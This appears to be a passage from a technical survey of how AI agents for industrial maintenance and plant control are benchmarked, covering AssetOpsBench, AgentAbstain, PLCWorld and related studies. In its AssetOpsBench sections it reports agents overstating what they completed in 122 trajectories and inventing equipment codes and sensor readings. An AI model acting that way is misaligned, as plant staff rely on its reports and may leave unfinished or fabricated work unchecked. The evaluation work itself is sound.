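An agent that is fast and cheap enough for a plant may still lack the records it needs. If the condenser temperature sensor on chiller 2 failed last month, more computing power won't recover the missing readings. To test whether the agent recognises a refrigerant leak, evaluators need records of past leaks, and few plants have many of these or will share them. Either shortage can occur without the other. A plant with excellent sensors may have had too few failures to build a test, and an agent that does well on a benchmark with data from many sensors may go to a plant that lacks half of them.

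### Gaps in the data at run time

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests maintenance agents on uncleaned records, using readings from four chillers and two air-handling units at a data centre, along with 11 years of work orders. The readings contain gaps and stretches in which the value never changes, mostly because machines stand idle or run only in some seasons, not because sensors are broken. Technicians often write up a job afterwards, so the dates of work orders don't match the readings exactly. Patel and colleagues deliberately kept these flaws to test how agents cope with them.

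An agent can also fail to find data that exists. An engineer might ask about the energy use of chiller 9, but the database may store it as "Power Input" under an equipment code. In *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) found that many failures on AssetOpsBench were failures of data access. Agents invented equipment codes, miscounted events spread over several documents and made up sensor readings. They put the same data into a database with explicit links between sites, machines and sensors, and had GPT-4 write queries for it instead of reading the documents. GPT-4's success rate rose from 65% to 82–83%. The researchers' company makes the database, so an independent repeat would be useful.

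*PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 99 maintenance tasks involving engines, bearings, batteries and similar equipment. Success rates fell by 21.3 percentage points when agents had to find the right dataset themselves instead of receiving it with the question.

An evaluator can create such limits, which last for the whole run, by editing a copy of a plant's records.

| Limit | How to vary it in a test | When to report that the data are insufficient |
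|---|---|---|
| Missing readings | Delete 10%, 30% or 60% of them, either scattered or in one block | The remaining readings fit several causes that need different repairs |
| Late readings | Release each reading only when it would have arrived | The newest reading is too old for the decision, such as whether to restart a chiller now |
| Inconsistent names | Rename a machine in one system, or give two machines similar names | Two machines fit the request equally well and no other record separates them |
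| Incomplete maintenance records | Delete a work order, or replace the date of the job with the date of the write-up | The diagnosis depends on whether a job took place, since a missing entry doesn't prove that it didn't |
| Restricted access | Withdraw permission for one source | Only the blocked source could settle the question |

The rule for late readings matters because a test on old records can easily give the agent data that arrived after the time of the prediction. *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (Chen, Zeng and Barros, 2026) prevents this on many of its datasets by allowing each prediction to use only the records received by that time.

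When a measurement is missing, the agent should look for another way to get the information. If it lacks the condenser temperature, for example, it can use the refrigerant's pressure to estimate the condensing temperature. Ren and colleagues likewise suggest that an agent can respond to missing or conflicting observations by making further queries or asking for clarification before it makes a plan.

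General knowledge can fill some gaps if the agent labels it. Another 88 AssetOpsBench tasks concern types of equipment that don't appear in the data. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru let a model add the missing facts to the database, tagged as model-derived, and their system then answered 81.8% of these tasks. Using general knowledge this way is reasonable for a question about how electric motors usually fail, but would be unacceptable for one about what a particular motor's sensor read yesterday.

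### A forecast for a chiller that was off

Scenario 507 in AssetOpsBench asks for the predicted energy consumption of Chiller 9 in the week of 27 April 2020, based on data from a site called MAIN. The expected solution has four steps:

1. The agent identifies the right machine and site, and finds the power input sensor.
2. It retrieves the past readings.
3. It notices that power input was 0.0 from 20 to 25 April because the chiller wasn't running.
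4. It reports that it can't make a forecast from these data, and explains why.

The readings arrive every 15 minutes, so six complete days contain 576 readings. A check that counts rows would pass, even though the readings don't show how much power the chiller draws when it runs.

A forecasting tool can still produce a prediction from 576 zeros. A prediction of zero assumes that the chiller will stay off, while 33,600 kWh, a week at 200 kW, assumes that it will restart immediately and run all week. When it restarts, if at all, and how long it runs depend on the site's operators, and the readings don't show their plans. A manager who receives either number with a fluent explanation has no reason to ask whether the chiller is on, and might buy electricity based on that number. A grader that checks only for a number in the right format would also accept either prediction.

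Another agent that receives the forecast may not question it either. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) gave agents questions that nobody could answer in advance, such as whether an asset's price would rise, along with a panel of supporting data. Invented data moved the agents towards acting as much as factual data did. Scenario 507 is easier to fix than a question about future prices, because the operating schedule might supply the missing fact.

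Zero could be a sensible guess, since a chiller that has been off for six days may well stay off. The most useful answer would probably be that consumption will be close to zero if the chiller stays off, and that someone should check when it is due to restart. A fair grader would accept this. Older readings might show how much the chiller uses when it runs, but not whether it will run next week.

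In scenario 511, the agent has to produce a forecast for the same chiller from the data of the week of 27 April, and this time it is supposed to train a forecasting model and save its predictions. So the chiller had presumably restarted by then, in which case a forecast of zero for scenario 507 would have been wrong.

### Testing when to act and when to stop

An agent that always produces a forecast can pass scenario 511 but fails 507, and one that always refuses does the reverse. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks designed so that neither approach passes both. The tasks in a pair differ by a single change to the instruction, the tools or the data, which makes one of them impossible or unsafe. The agent has to get both right, so if it ignored the content and acted with probability q each time, it would pass a pair with probability q(1 − q), which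 is at most 25%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, handling 59.5% of pairs correctly. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out but only 59.1% of those they should have declined. They handled 40% of pairs correctly when information was missing, ambiguous or conflicting, compared with 61% when tools were missing or broken. Their score was lowest for conflicting evidence, at 28%. An example at the chiller plant could be a work order that records a tube cleaning in March and an inspection report that describes the tubes as still dirty in April.

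Better access to data would not prevent most of these failures. When the problem emerged only during the run, 74% of failures to stop occurred after the agent had seen the problem in a tool result. Newer models may do better, and the tasks ran in simulated settings written by language models, not in real plants.

In 17.8% of runs where the agent should have declined, it took no harmful action but never explained that there was a problem. Liu and colleagues count these runs as failures, and an engineer who needed a diagnosis would probably do the same.

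Evaluators also need to decide whether to tell the agent that it may decline to answer. The standard instructions in *TS-Skill* (2026), a benchmark of questions about time series, explicitly allow the answer "Cannot be determined from the series shown." This can prevent wrong answers, but it also hints that some questions may be unanswerable. Running the test with and without this instruction would show whether the agent notices missing data without being prompted.

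Some benchmarks can't measure whether an agent recognises that its tools are inadequate. For example, Li and colleagues revised or rejected any PHMForge task that an expert couldn't solve with the available tools.

### Why evaluators have so few failures to work with

Patel and colleagues audited a public catalogue of 135 industrial datasets before building their own. Only one dataset included work orders or other operational context. Failure modes were mentioned in 53 (39%), usually just one or two per dataset. None supported a task that requires an agent to get from sensor history to a maintenance action. An evaluator could therefore use the public datasets to test whether a model detects a fault, but hardly ever to test whether an agent orders the right repair. The audit covers a single catalogue and was part of the case for a new benchmark, but with operational context in only one of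 135 datasets, these limitations are unlikely to change the conclusion.

Failures are rare in operating data partly because operators try to prevent them. If each chiller develops a refrigerant leak once every ten years, a plant with four chillers needs 75 years to record 30 leaks. Preventive maintenance removes further examples, because once a technician replaces a part, nobody learns how it would have failed. Operators can rarely run an expensive machine until it breaks, so laboratories often damage parts on purpose. Chen and colleagues note that CWRU, one of the most widely used bearing datasets, records artificial damage on only a handful of bearings.

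A large dataset may cover few machines: the 2.3 million sensor readings in AssetOpsBench come from only six. On a bearing dataset, three methods had published accuracies of 99.7–99.9%. Chen and colleagues had an AI agent rebuild the methods and test them on bearings excluded from training, where accuracy was 58–67%. They couldn't obtain the original data split, so differences in the set-up may explain part of the drop. Agents also did worse on unfamiliar equipment in PHMForge, where completion fell from 84.1% on familiar equipment to 42.7% when agents moved from bearings to motors without adaptation. That benchmark has no cooling or ventilation systems, so it offers little guidance for chillers.

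Companies have good reasons to keep the missing records private. Operating data can reveal output, downtime and weaknesses in a product, and a work order can prove that a company knew about a defect before an accident. The confidentiality agreements that keep some working systems unpublished can also cover their data. Records from offices and homes may also describe the occupants. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) therefore calls for evaluation methods that protect privacy alongside open benchmarks.

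### Four sources of test cases

Evaluators who can't get enough original records have four main alternatives, which they can combine. Experts can write tasks, usually around whatever real data they have. A simulator can compute how a machine behaves and let the agent act on the simulated machine. A statistical or language model can generate synthetic records, which are artificial readings or work orders. Evaluators can also use anonymised records, which are real ones without identifying details. Leakage here means that test material ends up in a model's training data, so a good score may reflect memory.

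| Source | Realism | Cost | Risk of leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-written tasks | High if they follow real requests and records | High, because experts write and check each one | High once questions and answers are public |
| Simulation | Good for the physics it includes, poor for human habits such as late paperwork | High to build, low for each extra case | Low if the evaluator keeps creating new cases |
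| Synthetic records | Varies with the generator, which may produce physically impossible readings | Low, apart from checking | Low if the records are new for each test |
| Anonymised records | Highest, if anonymisation leaves the useful links intact | Moderate, mainly for legal review and cleaning | Low while private, high after publication |

Building the 141 main scenarios in AssetOpsBench took 18 months of work with reliability engineers, or about eight scenarios a month. Patel and colleagues then asked experts to rate the realism of 25 of them. The averaged ratings were highly reliable (0.88, where 1 is perfect), although individual raters often disagreed. Reliable ratings can still be low, so these figures are weak evidence that the scenarios are realistic.

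Automatic generation is much faster. Software produced all the AgentAbstain tasks and their settings, and three people who checked 100 pairs judged 94–98% of them well designed. Even a well-designed task may not resemble anything that happens in a plant. Simulation helps because the evaluator introduces each fault and so knows its true cause, whereas a real work order records only what a technician believed the cause to be.

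Deleting names is not enough to anonymise records, because an unusual breakdown may still identify the plant, but further changes can distort the data. If the evaluator replaces "chiller 2" with different codes in the sensor database and the work orders, the agent can no longer match the two sets of records. Moving all dates by five months preserves the intervals but puts the summer load in winter.

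Leakage is a realistic concern because leading models recognise public industrial data. When given only the task documentation, with the names removed, GPT-6 Astra identified 22 of the 24 datasets that Chen and colleagues used. Recognition doesn't seem to have helped much, since Astra's lead over automated model-building software was about as large on little-known datasets (24 points) as on famous ones (23 points). But the agents in that study had to build a predictor for machines they hadn't seen, whereas a benchmark whose written answers are online gives a model more to memorise.

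### Whether results on synthetic data carry over

Some of the industrial publications that Henkel and colleagues reviewed propose generating more synthetic data. Whether that is wise depends on how well results on synthetic data predict results in a plant, and the evidence on this from 2026 is limited.

The closest measurements come from robot arms. *FactoryBench* (2026) replayed 1,155 recorded pick-and-place runs in a simulator. The simulated joint angles differed from the recorded ones by 3.65 degrees on average, and the tool position by 13 millimetres. The median error in tool orientation was 2.6 radians, or about 149 degrees. This error may come partly from mismatched coordinate systems, but it would ruin any test that depended on orientation. *FactoryNet* (2026) reports a similar replay and catalogues faults that researchers induced. Both studies compare signals from laboratory robots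 and do not measure whether maintenance agents succeed.

Experience with robots that learn in simulation also suggests that how well simulated training carries over to the real world depends on the task. According to *Physical AI* (2026), controllers for walking robots now routinely work in the real world without further training, while tasks that depend on contact, soft materials or vision usually need some real data. None of this work compares an agent's score on synthetic plant records with its score at a real plant, so a high score on synthetic chiller faults is not yet a reason to expect similar performance in operation.

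A plant can check on a small scale whether synthetic cases can stand in for real ones. It could take 30 solved cases from its own files, create a synthetic version of each, and run several agents on both sets. If the agents fail on the same kinds of fault and rank in roughly the same order on both, synthetic cases are good enough for comparing new versions of an agent. The real cases should stay private and be used for the final decision. An outside developer can still take part by delivering the agent as a sealed program and receiving only the scores.

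## Benchmarks for industrial agent tasks

A plant with too few solved cases of its own can start with a public benchmark. Few industrial benchmarks exist, and they cover very different jobs, from diagnosing machines to writing the programs that control them. AssetOpsBench is closest to the chiller agent's work, since four of the six machines in its sensor data are chillers.

### Inside AssetOpsBench

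Each of the 141 scenarios pairs a request with a description of what a correct response must contain. In a typical request, an operator asks for an alert whenever a machine's power use is heading well above its normal range for the past 30 days. A few scenarios require a judgement that spans many years, such as whether rising repair bills justify replacing a machine.

To answer, an agent can draw on 2.3 million sensor readings, 4,200 work orders and 53 expert entries on how parts fail. Four specialist agents share more than 15 tools for this:

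- The sensor agent finds machines and fetches their readings.
- The failure-mode agent works out which sensors would reveal which fault.
- The time-series agent makes forecasts and looks for anomalies.
- The work-order agent writes and runs code to analyse maintenance records.

One specialist agent is enough for 99 of the scenarios, while the other 42 need several to work together. Patel and colleagues tried two ways of coordinating them. In Agent-As-Tool, a supervisor agent calls a specialist, reads the reply and decides which one to call next. In Plan-Execute, a planner divides the request into steps in advance, a reviewer checks the plan, and an orchestrator carries it out, passing results between specialists through a shared memory. If an engineer asks why chiller 2 is losing efficiency and the sensor agent returns an unexpected list, the supervisor can change its next question, whereas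 the planner has already set the remaining steps.

An LLM judge then reads the request, the trajectory and the description of a correct response. It scores the trajectory from 0 to 1 on each of three criteria: whether the agent completed the task, whether it retrieved the right data, and whether the result is sound. The judge grades every trajectory five times and the benchmark uses the average. The agent gets one attempt per scenario. Patel and colleagues adopt pass^k as their metric but report it only for k = 1, so their results don't measure consistency across repeated attempts.

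### What the models scored

GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, had the highest completion rate under a supervisor, at 65%, but completed only 38% of tasks when it had to plan in advance. The best rate for any model with advance planning was 46%. Patel and colleagues suggest that mistakes in an advance plan carry through to later steps.

Planning did reduce the number of tool calls for some models, but it often saved little time:

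| Model and type of scenario | Supervisor | Advance plan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, one specialist | 6.0 steps, 104 s | 2.6 steps, 93 s |
| GPT-4.1, several specialists | 6.4 steps, 218 s | 2.9 steps, 180 s |
| Llama 4 Maverick, one specialist | 4.3 steps, 120 s | 4.0 steps, 385 s |
| Llama 4 Maverick, several specialists | 4.5 steps, 137 s | 3.9 steps, 377 s |
| Mistral Large, one specialist | 4.9 steps, 347 s | 2.7 steps, 187 s |
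| Mistral Large, several specialists | 5.2 steps, 289 s | 3.0 steps, 210 s |

GPT-4.1 gained 11 to 38 seconds per scenario and lost 27 percentage points. Llama 4 Maverick took almost the same number of steps with or without a plan, but needed about three times as long with one. Mistral Large looks slow under a supervisor partly because, in one extreme run, a tool spent a long time reading a large history file.

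Small models did well on some tasks and badly on others. Granite 3.3, with 8 billion parameters, solved 15 of 20 sensor tasks and 18 of 22 failure-mode tasks, but only 2 of 36 work-order tasks. Llama 3.3 70B solved 7 of those 36. A plant that has to run its model on site could get reasonable help with sensor queries from a small model but still need a stronger one for work orders.

These scores are old. In May 2026, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru still listed GPT-4.1's 65% as the highest score on the published leaderboard. Models from late 2026 would probably do better, but it is unclear by how much. The improvement may be smaller than expected, since GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did about as well as GPT-4 when using the linked database that Mandarapu and Kunkunuru built. On the scenarios that need several specialists, success stayed at 40%, mainly because 12 of the 20 required a forecasting or anomaly model,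 which no database query can replace.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru also wrote a program that uses no language model. It matches known kinds of question to prepared answers and queries, and it passed 137 of 139 scenarios. In 53 of them it returned stored expert knowledge without reading the plant's data. They say they wrote the rules to fit these families of scenario, and they treat the result as an upper limit for what a good database can do. A high score on public scenarios can therefore mean little, because someone who has read the questions can write a program that scores 99% but may well fail on an engineer's next question.

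AssetOpsBench keeps growing, so a score has to be reported with the benchmark version. By May 2026 the public release had 467 scenarios, including 120 on monitoring rules and 75 on predicting and classifying faults.

### How far the judge agrees with experts

To choose a judge, Patel and colleagues compared the grades of several models with those of four experts on 40 tasks. GPT-4.1 matched the experts on 69% of grades, with a kappa of 0.44. Llama 4 Maverick did substantially better and became the judge.

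The reported kappas are 0.62 for task completion, 0.71 for result verification and 0.79 for data retrieval. They appear in a passage about validating the judge but are described as agreement "across experts", so they could measure either the judge's agreement with the experts or the experts' agreement with each other. In both cases, agreement was lowest on task completion, the criterion behind the headline 65%. The judge, Llama 4 Maverick, was also one of the seven models tested, so it graded its own work.

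### What 881 trajectories revealed

Patel and colleagues also examined about 881 trajectories from the supervisor arrangement. Calls to ready-made tools ran properly more often than code the agents wrote. Tool errors were concentrated in a few tools, including a file reader and an anomaly detector, and often involved invalid inputs or invented parameters.

They labelled the same trajectories with the 14 failure modes of MAST, and failures of system design were the most common group. An automated diagnosis could add up to two new failure modes per trajectory. It found 160 cases of ineffective error recovery, 122 in which the agent overstated what it had completed, and 110 of superfluous or ambiguous output. The overstatements would worry a plant manager most, because staff are unlikely to check a job that the agent reports as done.

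Agents failed to ask for clarification about 10% of the time. To address this, Patel and colleagues let the specialist agents question the supervisor agent at any point, then reran the whole benchmark with Llama 4 Maverick. Its completion rate rose from 59% to 66%, just above GPT-4.1. The true size of the gain is uncertain because it amounts to about ten scenarios, each version was run only once, and Llama 4 Maverick graded itself. Still, a plant whose agents tend to guess at unclear requests could easily try the change.

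Results on other equipment varied widely. Patel and colleagues wrote 162 further scenarios. On the 15 about compressor faults, which used the MetroPT-3 dataset from a metro train, the completion rate was 26.7% (4 of 15). The agents were nearly perfect on 42 scenarios from a production system that assesses machine health from work orders. They may have done so well because the tasks and data came from a working product, whose developers had presumably fixed many of the problems. A plant can't predict from the 65% figure which of these results it will get.

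### A competition with hidden scenarios

Between September and November 2025, teams competed to improve the AssetOpsBench agents. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) analyse the outcome in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*. Every entry used the same model, Llama 3 70B, so teams could change only the software around it. In one track they rewrote the planning instructions, and in the other the code that carries out a plan. They could test their entries on 11 public scenarios. The organisers then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden scenarios about types of machine the teams hadn't seen.

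In the planning track, teams that did well on the public scenarios also tended to do well on the hidden ones (a rank correlation of 0.69), although scores fell by 11 points on average. In the execution track, the correlation was −0.13. The public leader solved 8 public scenarios but only 5 hidden ones, while two other teams rose from 5 to 7. The retrospective concludes that public execution scores do not predict hidden performance. That is too strong for a sample of 13 teams, since a true correlation of 0.4 could produce the same result. But even a correlation of 0.4 would be too weak for a buyer who wants the leaderboard to predict performance on unfamiliar machines.

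The final ranking was also fragile. One component of the score, with a nominal weight of 10%, ran from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100, so it hardly affected the total. Either correcting the scale or weighting the two tracks equally would have swapped first and second place.

Patel and colleagues found that the strongest execution entries selected and cleaned up responses, controlled how much earlier text the model received, and fell back on an alternative when a step failed. None of these entries introduced a new kind of agent, and a plant could add the same techniques to its own scaffold with ordinary engineering.

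### Control programs in a simulated plant

An agent that writes PLC control programs affects machinery more directly than one that drafts work orders. Such a program can look right and still fail once the equipment moves. For example, a program might close a gripper, wait a fixed time and then raise a lift. If the gripper takes slightly longer to close than the program waits, the lift rises without the workpiece.

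A syntax check can't find this error. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PLCWorld*, therefore run each generated program against a simulated plant:

1. The model receives a specification with the goal, the sensor and control signals, the response times of the devices, a deadline and the safety rules.
2. It writes a program in Structured Text, a standard text language for PLCs.
3. A basic check confirms that the program has the required structure, declares its signals correctly and uses only supported commands.
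4. The program reads the sensors and sets its outputs. The simulator moves the devices and workpieces accordingly, calculates the new sensor readings, and the cycle repeats.
5. The evaluator looks at the state of the plant to decide whether the program completed the task and, separately, whether it broke a safety rule.

The benchmark has 100 tasks, half on controlling motion and half on handling materials. Easy tasks involve one basic function, medium tasks combine functions within one job, and hard tasks have independent jobs that share equipment. Each program runs under several conditions within the range the specification allows, for a total of 473 combinations of task and condition. For example, the gripper might need 0.10 seconds in one condition and 0.20 seconds in another.

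Kim and colleagues measure how much the basic check misses:

execution gap = accepted cases with a failed task or a safety violation ÷ all accepted cases

A case is accepted if its program passed the check in step 3. In the table, clean success is the share of all cases in which the task was completed without an observed violation. The violation rate covers only cases that ran in the simulator.

| Model | Task success | Clean success | Violation rate | Accepted | Execution gap |
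|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.7% | 61.5% | 16.6% | 98.2% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.2% | 57.2% | 14.9% | 82.5% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.4% | 48.4% | 21.1% | 72.4% | 33.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.2% | 46.2% | 26.3% | 91.5% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 38.3% | 34.6% | 27.1% | 65.1% | 46.9% |
| GPT-4o | 2.2% | 1.9% | 26.5% | 15.4% | 87.7% |

More than a third of GPT-5.5's accepted cases went wrong in the plant. Gemini 3.8 Flash has a smaller gap between accepted cases and clean successes, but it also has fewer clean successes, because the check rejected more of its programs before they could run and fail. The gap is therefore a poor way to rank models, though it is a good measure of how many faulty programs a check accepts.

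Gemini 3.1 Pro broke a safety rule in 71 of its 758 successful cases, or about one in eleven. But a low violation rate alone is not a sign of quality, because an agent that moves nothing is unlikely to cause a collision. On easy motion tasks, GPT-4o had no violations but completed only 7.8% of the cases.

GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 84% of both easy and medium cases but in only 24.5% of hard ones. On hard motion tasks, 65% of its runs broke a safety rule. Kim and colleagues caution that shared equipment may not be the only reason, since hard tasks also have far more signals, with an average of 128 in a hard motion task compared with 9 in an easy one.

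Each model wrote three programs for every task. GPT-5.5's success rate was 63.4%, 61.1% and 63.4% in the three rounds, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranged from 49.3% to 56.0%. The difference between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash is too small to tell which is better.

### When the checker shares the mistake

In those tests the models wrote each program in one go, without tools or feedback. Kim and colleagues also adapted four published workflows that use GPT-5.5 to plan, check and repair a program before submitting it. None was clearly better than asking GPT-5.5 directly. The best, AutoPLC, scored 1.9 percentage points higher than a matched direct run, with a confidence interval from −6.3 to 10.4. SemaPLC scored 5.7 points lower than direct generation in the main test. On a smaller set, it used a median of 524,000 tokens per task, about 45 times as many as direct generation.

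A program can pass its checks and still not work, as one failure of the Agents4PLC workflow shows. The task was to release a workpiece onto a receiver, and a sensor signal confirmed that the workpiece had arrived. The workflow interpreted this signal as meaning that the receiver was ready, so its program waited for the signal before opening the gripper. The signal could come only after the gripper had opened, so in the simulator the gripper stayed closed until time ran out. The program still passed its checks because the workflow had derived the test properties from the same specification, with the same misinterpretation.

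To check their evaluator, Kim and colleagues had four practitioners review all the tasks, which led to 18 revisions. They also confirmed that a reference program for each task succeeded under every condition, and that each of 542 deliberately faulty programs triggered the rule designed to catch it. But nobody has compared the simulated devices with measurements from physical ones, and the simulator leaves out contact forces and deformation. A program that passes still needs an engineer's review and a test on the plant's own equipment before the plant runs it.

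### Silent faults in a factory

Köhle and colleagues tested agents that operate a factory directly. Their simulated factory has nine challenges, and each setup ran every challenge ten times. Six are ordinary production orders, including one with a failed inspection. The other three contain a fault that no tool reports:

| Fault | Coordinator with module agents | Module agents without coordinator | Single agent |
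|---|---|---|---|
| All blocks in one assembly station are defective | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| A station reports inserting blocks but places none | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| A conveyor section reports moving a plate that stays put | 100% | 50% | 40% |

Every setup succeeded on 90% to 100% of the ordinary orders, so a benchmark without faults would have shown almost no difference between them. The coordinator, which sees the whole transport network, always found a way around the blocked conveyor. But it usually failed to recognise that it should switch assembly stations, which the single agent managed every time. A plant's choice of setup could reasonably depend on whether its conveyors or its stations break down more often.

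### Simulation models that run but give wrong answers

Engineers often simulate a production line before changing it, for example to decide how much storage to put between machines. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026) tests whether agents can build these simulations from a written description. Its 18 tasks range from a single machine to two real production lines, and each has a reference simulation. An agent's simulation counts as valid only if its throughput and machine use are within 5% of the reference and its queues and waiting times are within 15%, with a statistical test to allow for random variation.

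Claude Opus 5.5 built a valid model in 93 of 108 attempts (86%). A valid model took about two minutes and cost an estimated $1.14 on the newer of two tool interfaces. In one task, the agents were told that demand had doubled. The starting model already included this increase, but the agents doubled demand again every time. Opus's success rate is 91% without this ambiguous task.

Across all 243 attempts in the main tests, which included a second model and different sets of tools, 36 failed. Six ran out of tokens. The other 30 produced a simulation model that ran normally but gave wrong answers, and checking that each one built and ran caught none of them. Half of these 30 came from the same mistake on one task, where the agents stopped two machines for the operator's break but not the operator. The simulation therefore showed the operator as busy 94% of the time instead of the correct 88%.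 Because this happened in 15 of 18 attempts, a majority vote over several runs would only have confirmed the error.

Eight further checks, such as whether an operator works while the machine is stopped, together caught 16 of the 30 silent errors but also raised false alarms on 10% of the valid models. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira wrote these checks after seeing the failures, so the checks would probably catch a smaller share of new errors. Comparison with a reference model was the only method that found every error, but a plant designing a new line won't have one.

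The tasks are small compared with real plants, so the researchers also had an agent rebuild a published model of a robotic welding workshop. The two models gave different results because of an error in the published one, which experts had built. After the error was corrected, the results matched to within 1%.

### Power lines and IT systems

*Multi-Modal Agents for Power Distribution Defect Detection* (Quan, 2026) tests power-line inspection agents on 26,803 real photographs from drones and field inspections, covering 31 kinds of defect. An agent has to recognise the defect, judge how serious it is, and then use tools to look up guidance, write a report or send an alert.

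| Model | Right tool chosen | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | 79.6% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.0% | 21.6% |
| Step3 | 70.8% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 31.6% | 3.4% |

GLM-4.5V chose the right tool most often but completed fewer tasks than Step3. One wrong step can ruin the steps that follow, so per-step accuracy is a poor measure of task completion. Defect grading also depends on earlier steps. Models rated severity correctly in 32–43% of cases overall, but in over 90% of the cases where they had recognised the defect correctly. Operators who want better severity ratings should therefore improve recognition first. Giving the models a few labelled examples improved recognition a great deal. Without them, most models could identify fewer than 10% of items.

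ITBench, a 2025 benchmark for IT operations, covers work such as keeping online services running and auditing systems. Patel and colleagues consider this kind of benchmark of limited use for machinery because it doesn't combine sensor readings over time with maintenance text.

### What each benchmark reports

| Benchmark | Repeated runs | Injected faults | Safety score | Latency | Cost | Real plant data |
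|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssetOpsBench | No, only repeated grading | No, but natural gaps in the data | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| PLCWorld | 3 programs per task | No, only normal variation | Yes | On 18 tasks | Tokens only | No, but tasks follow real project files |
| Simulated factory (Köhle and colleagues) | 10 | Yes, silent faults | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Simulation modelling (Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira) | 3 per set-up | No | No | Yes | Yes | For two production lines |
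| Power-line inspection (Quan) | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

None of the five benchmarks combines real plant data, repeated runs, fault injection and safety scoring. AssetOpsBench and the power-line study rely most on real plant data, but they are also the two that ran each agent only once. Only one benchmark injects faults and only one scores safety, both in simulation. Using simulation is partly unavoidable, since nobody will let an experimental agent break safety rules on a working production line. Repeated runs, however, need only computing time, and AssetOpsBench could add them without new data.

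### Why there is no common test

Most of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no benchmark. Five built their own, but these are hard to reuse because the tasks are so specific. The teams describe several obstacles to benchmarking. Regulated fields have no public data, so experts have to create the test cases, and two teams spent months collecting and labelling them. Another team found a standard benchmark infeasible because it adapts its agent to each client's tools and local ways of speaking. Verification is also a problem. A coding agent can run its program and check whether the tests pass, but a mistake by an agent that prepares insurance requests may show up only when a patient's approval is delayed.

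Few of those teams work in factories, but industrial benchmarks face the same obstacles. Kim and colleagues derived their tasks from 2,201 project files and related documents that they can't publish, so outsiders can't check how realistic the tasks are. To protect the photographs, Quan tested only models that could run locally or met data-security rules, so a grid operator can't learn from the study how much better the leading commercial models would be.

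Structured Text is part of the international standard IEC 61131-3, but compilers differ in which programs they accept. A second compiler rejected 31 of PLCWorld's 100 reference programs because it handles number types differently. A model could therefore lose points for code that another compiler would accept.

Two other standards shape AssetOpsBench. ISO 55000 covers the management of equipment over its life, and ISO 14224 covers how to record reliability and maintenance data. They give different sites a shared vocabulary for machines and failures. *Synthetic Scenario Generation for Evaluation of Industry 4.0 Agents* (2026), a July extension of AssetOpsBench, adds electrical transformers and generates scenarios from engineering standards, whereas the original relied on experts to write each one. Generating scenarios this way could take much less work, and two plants that follow the same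 standard could produce comparable tests. But the standards cover only equipment and its records, not how often to run an agent, which faults to inject or how to count a dangerous success.

### Shared benchmarks and a plant's own tests

A shared benchmark is good at exposing weaknesses that matter at any plant. GPT-5.5 had trouble with shared equipment in PLCWorld and would probably have the same trouble at a particular factory, and a model that solves 2 of 36 work-order tasks is a poor candidate for writing work orders. Outsiders can also inspect a public benchmark. The AssetOpsBench team reported the scoring error in its own competition and released the scoring records, so others can look for more errors.

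PLCWorld can't test whether an agent understands a particular site. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) describes an assistant that writes PLC programs for a machine that sorts coloured discs. Kersting and Benndorf gave it the list of signals, the labels and the existing programs, but still had to explain where the disc magazines were, what each sensor meant and which way the belt ran. In their experience, agents often write correct code only when they know the real set-up of the plant. PLCWorld puts all such facts in the specification, which makes the comparison between models fair but leaves out a part of the job that may be difficult in practice. Kersting and Benndorf have not yet measured how much the extra knowledge helps.

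A plant should use public scores to rule out weak agents and its own test cases to choose among the rest. In the AssetOpsBench competition, teams submitted their agents as code, which kept the hidden scenarios inside the organisers' environment, but submitting this way took some effort. Of 300 submissions, 53 failed because they didn't meet the technical requirements, and only 11 of 149 registered teams obtained a full ranking.

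Plants could also agree on a format for test cases while keeping the cases private. PLCWorld's specifications are a good model. For the chiller agent, each case would specify the question, the records available at the time, how late or incomplete the readings may be, the deadline for a draft work order, and the actions the agent must never take. Every plant would run each case the same number of times and report failures, violations, time and cost separately. The scores would still come from different machines, but a buyer could see whether an agent that works at one site also works at five others.

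## Whether the measurements can be trusted

An agent's scores at several plants can be compared only if 80% means the same thing at each. One plant's test cases may contain wrong reference answers, another may have a lenient grader, and a third may have tested the agent before its supplier updated the model. Any of these can shift a score by more than the gap between two competing agents.

### Tasks with wrong answers

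In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks in the airline part of τ-bench, including wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues based their main results on the other 26 tasks, then compared them with results on all 50. Every agent had a substantially higher success rate on the 26 tasks. Safety and predictability also improved for almost all agents, and calibration improved most. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

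The way the metrics are calculated explains much of this pattern. Suppose an agent solves 80% of sound tasks, always states 80% confidence, and is always marked wrong on the 24 faulty tasks. Its success rate on the full set is about 42%, and its calibration error rises from 0 to 0.38, because wrong answer keys make justified confidence look excessive. Its robustness ratio stays the same, because the faulty tasks lower the normal and disturbed success rates by the same proportion. Its outcome consistency may even rise, since repeated failure counts as consistent.

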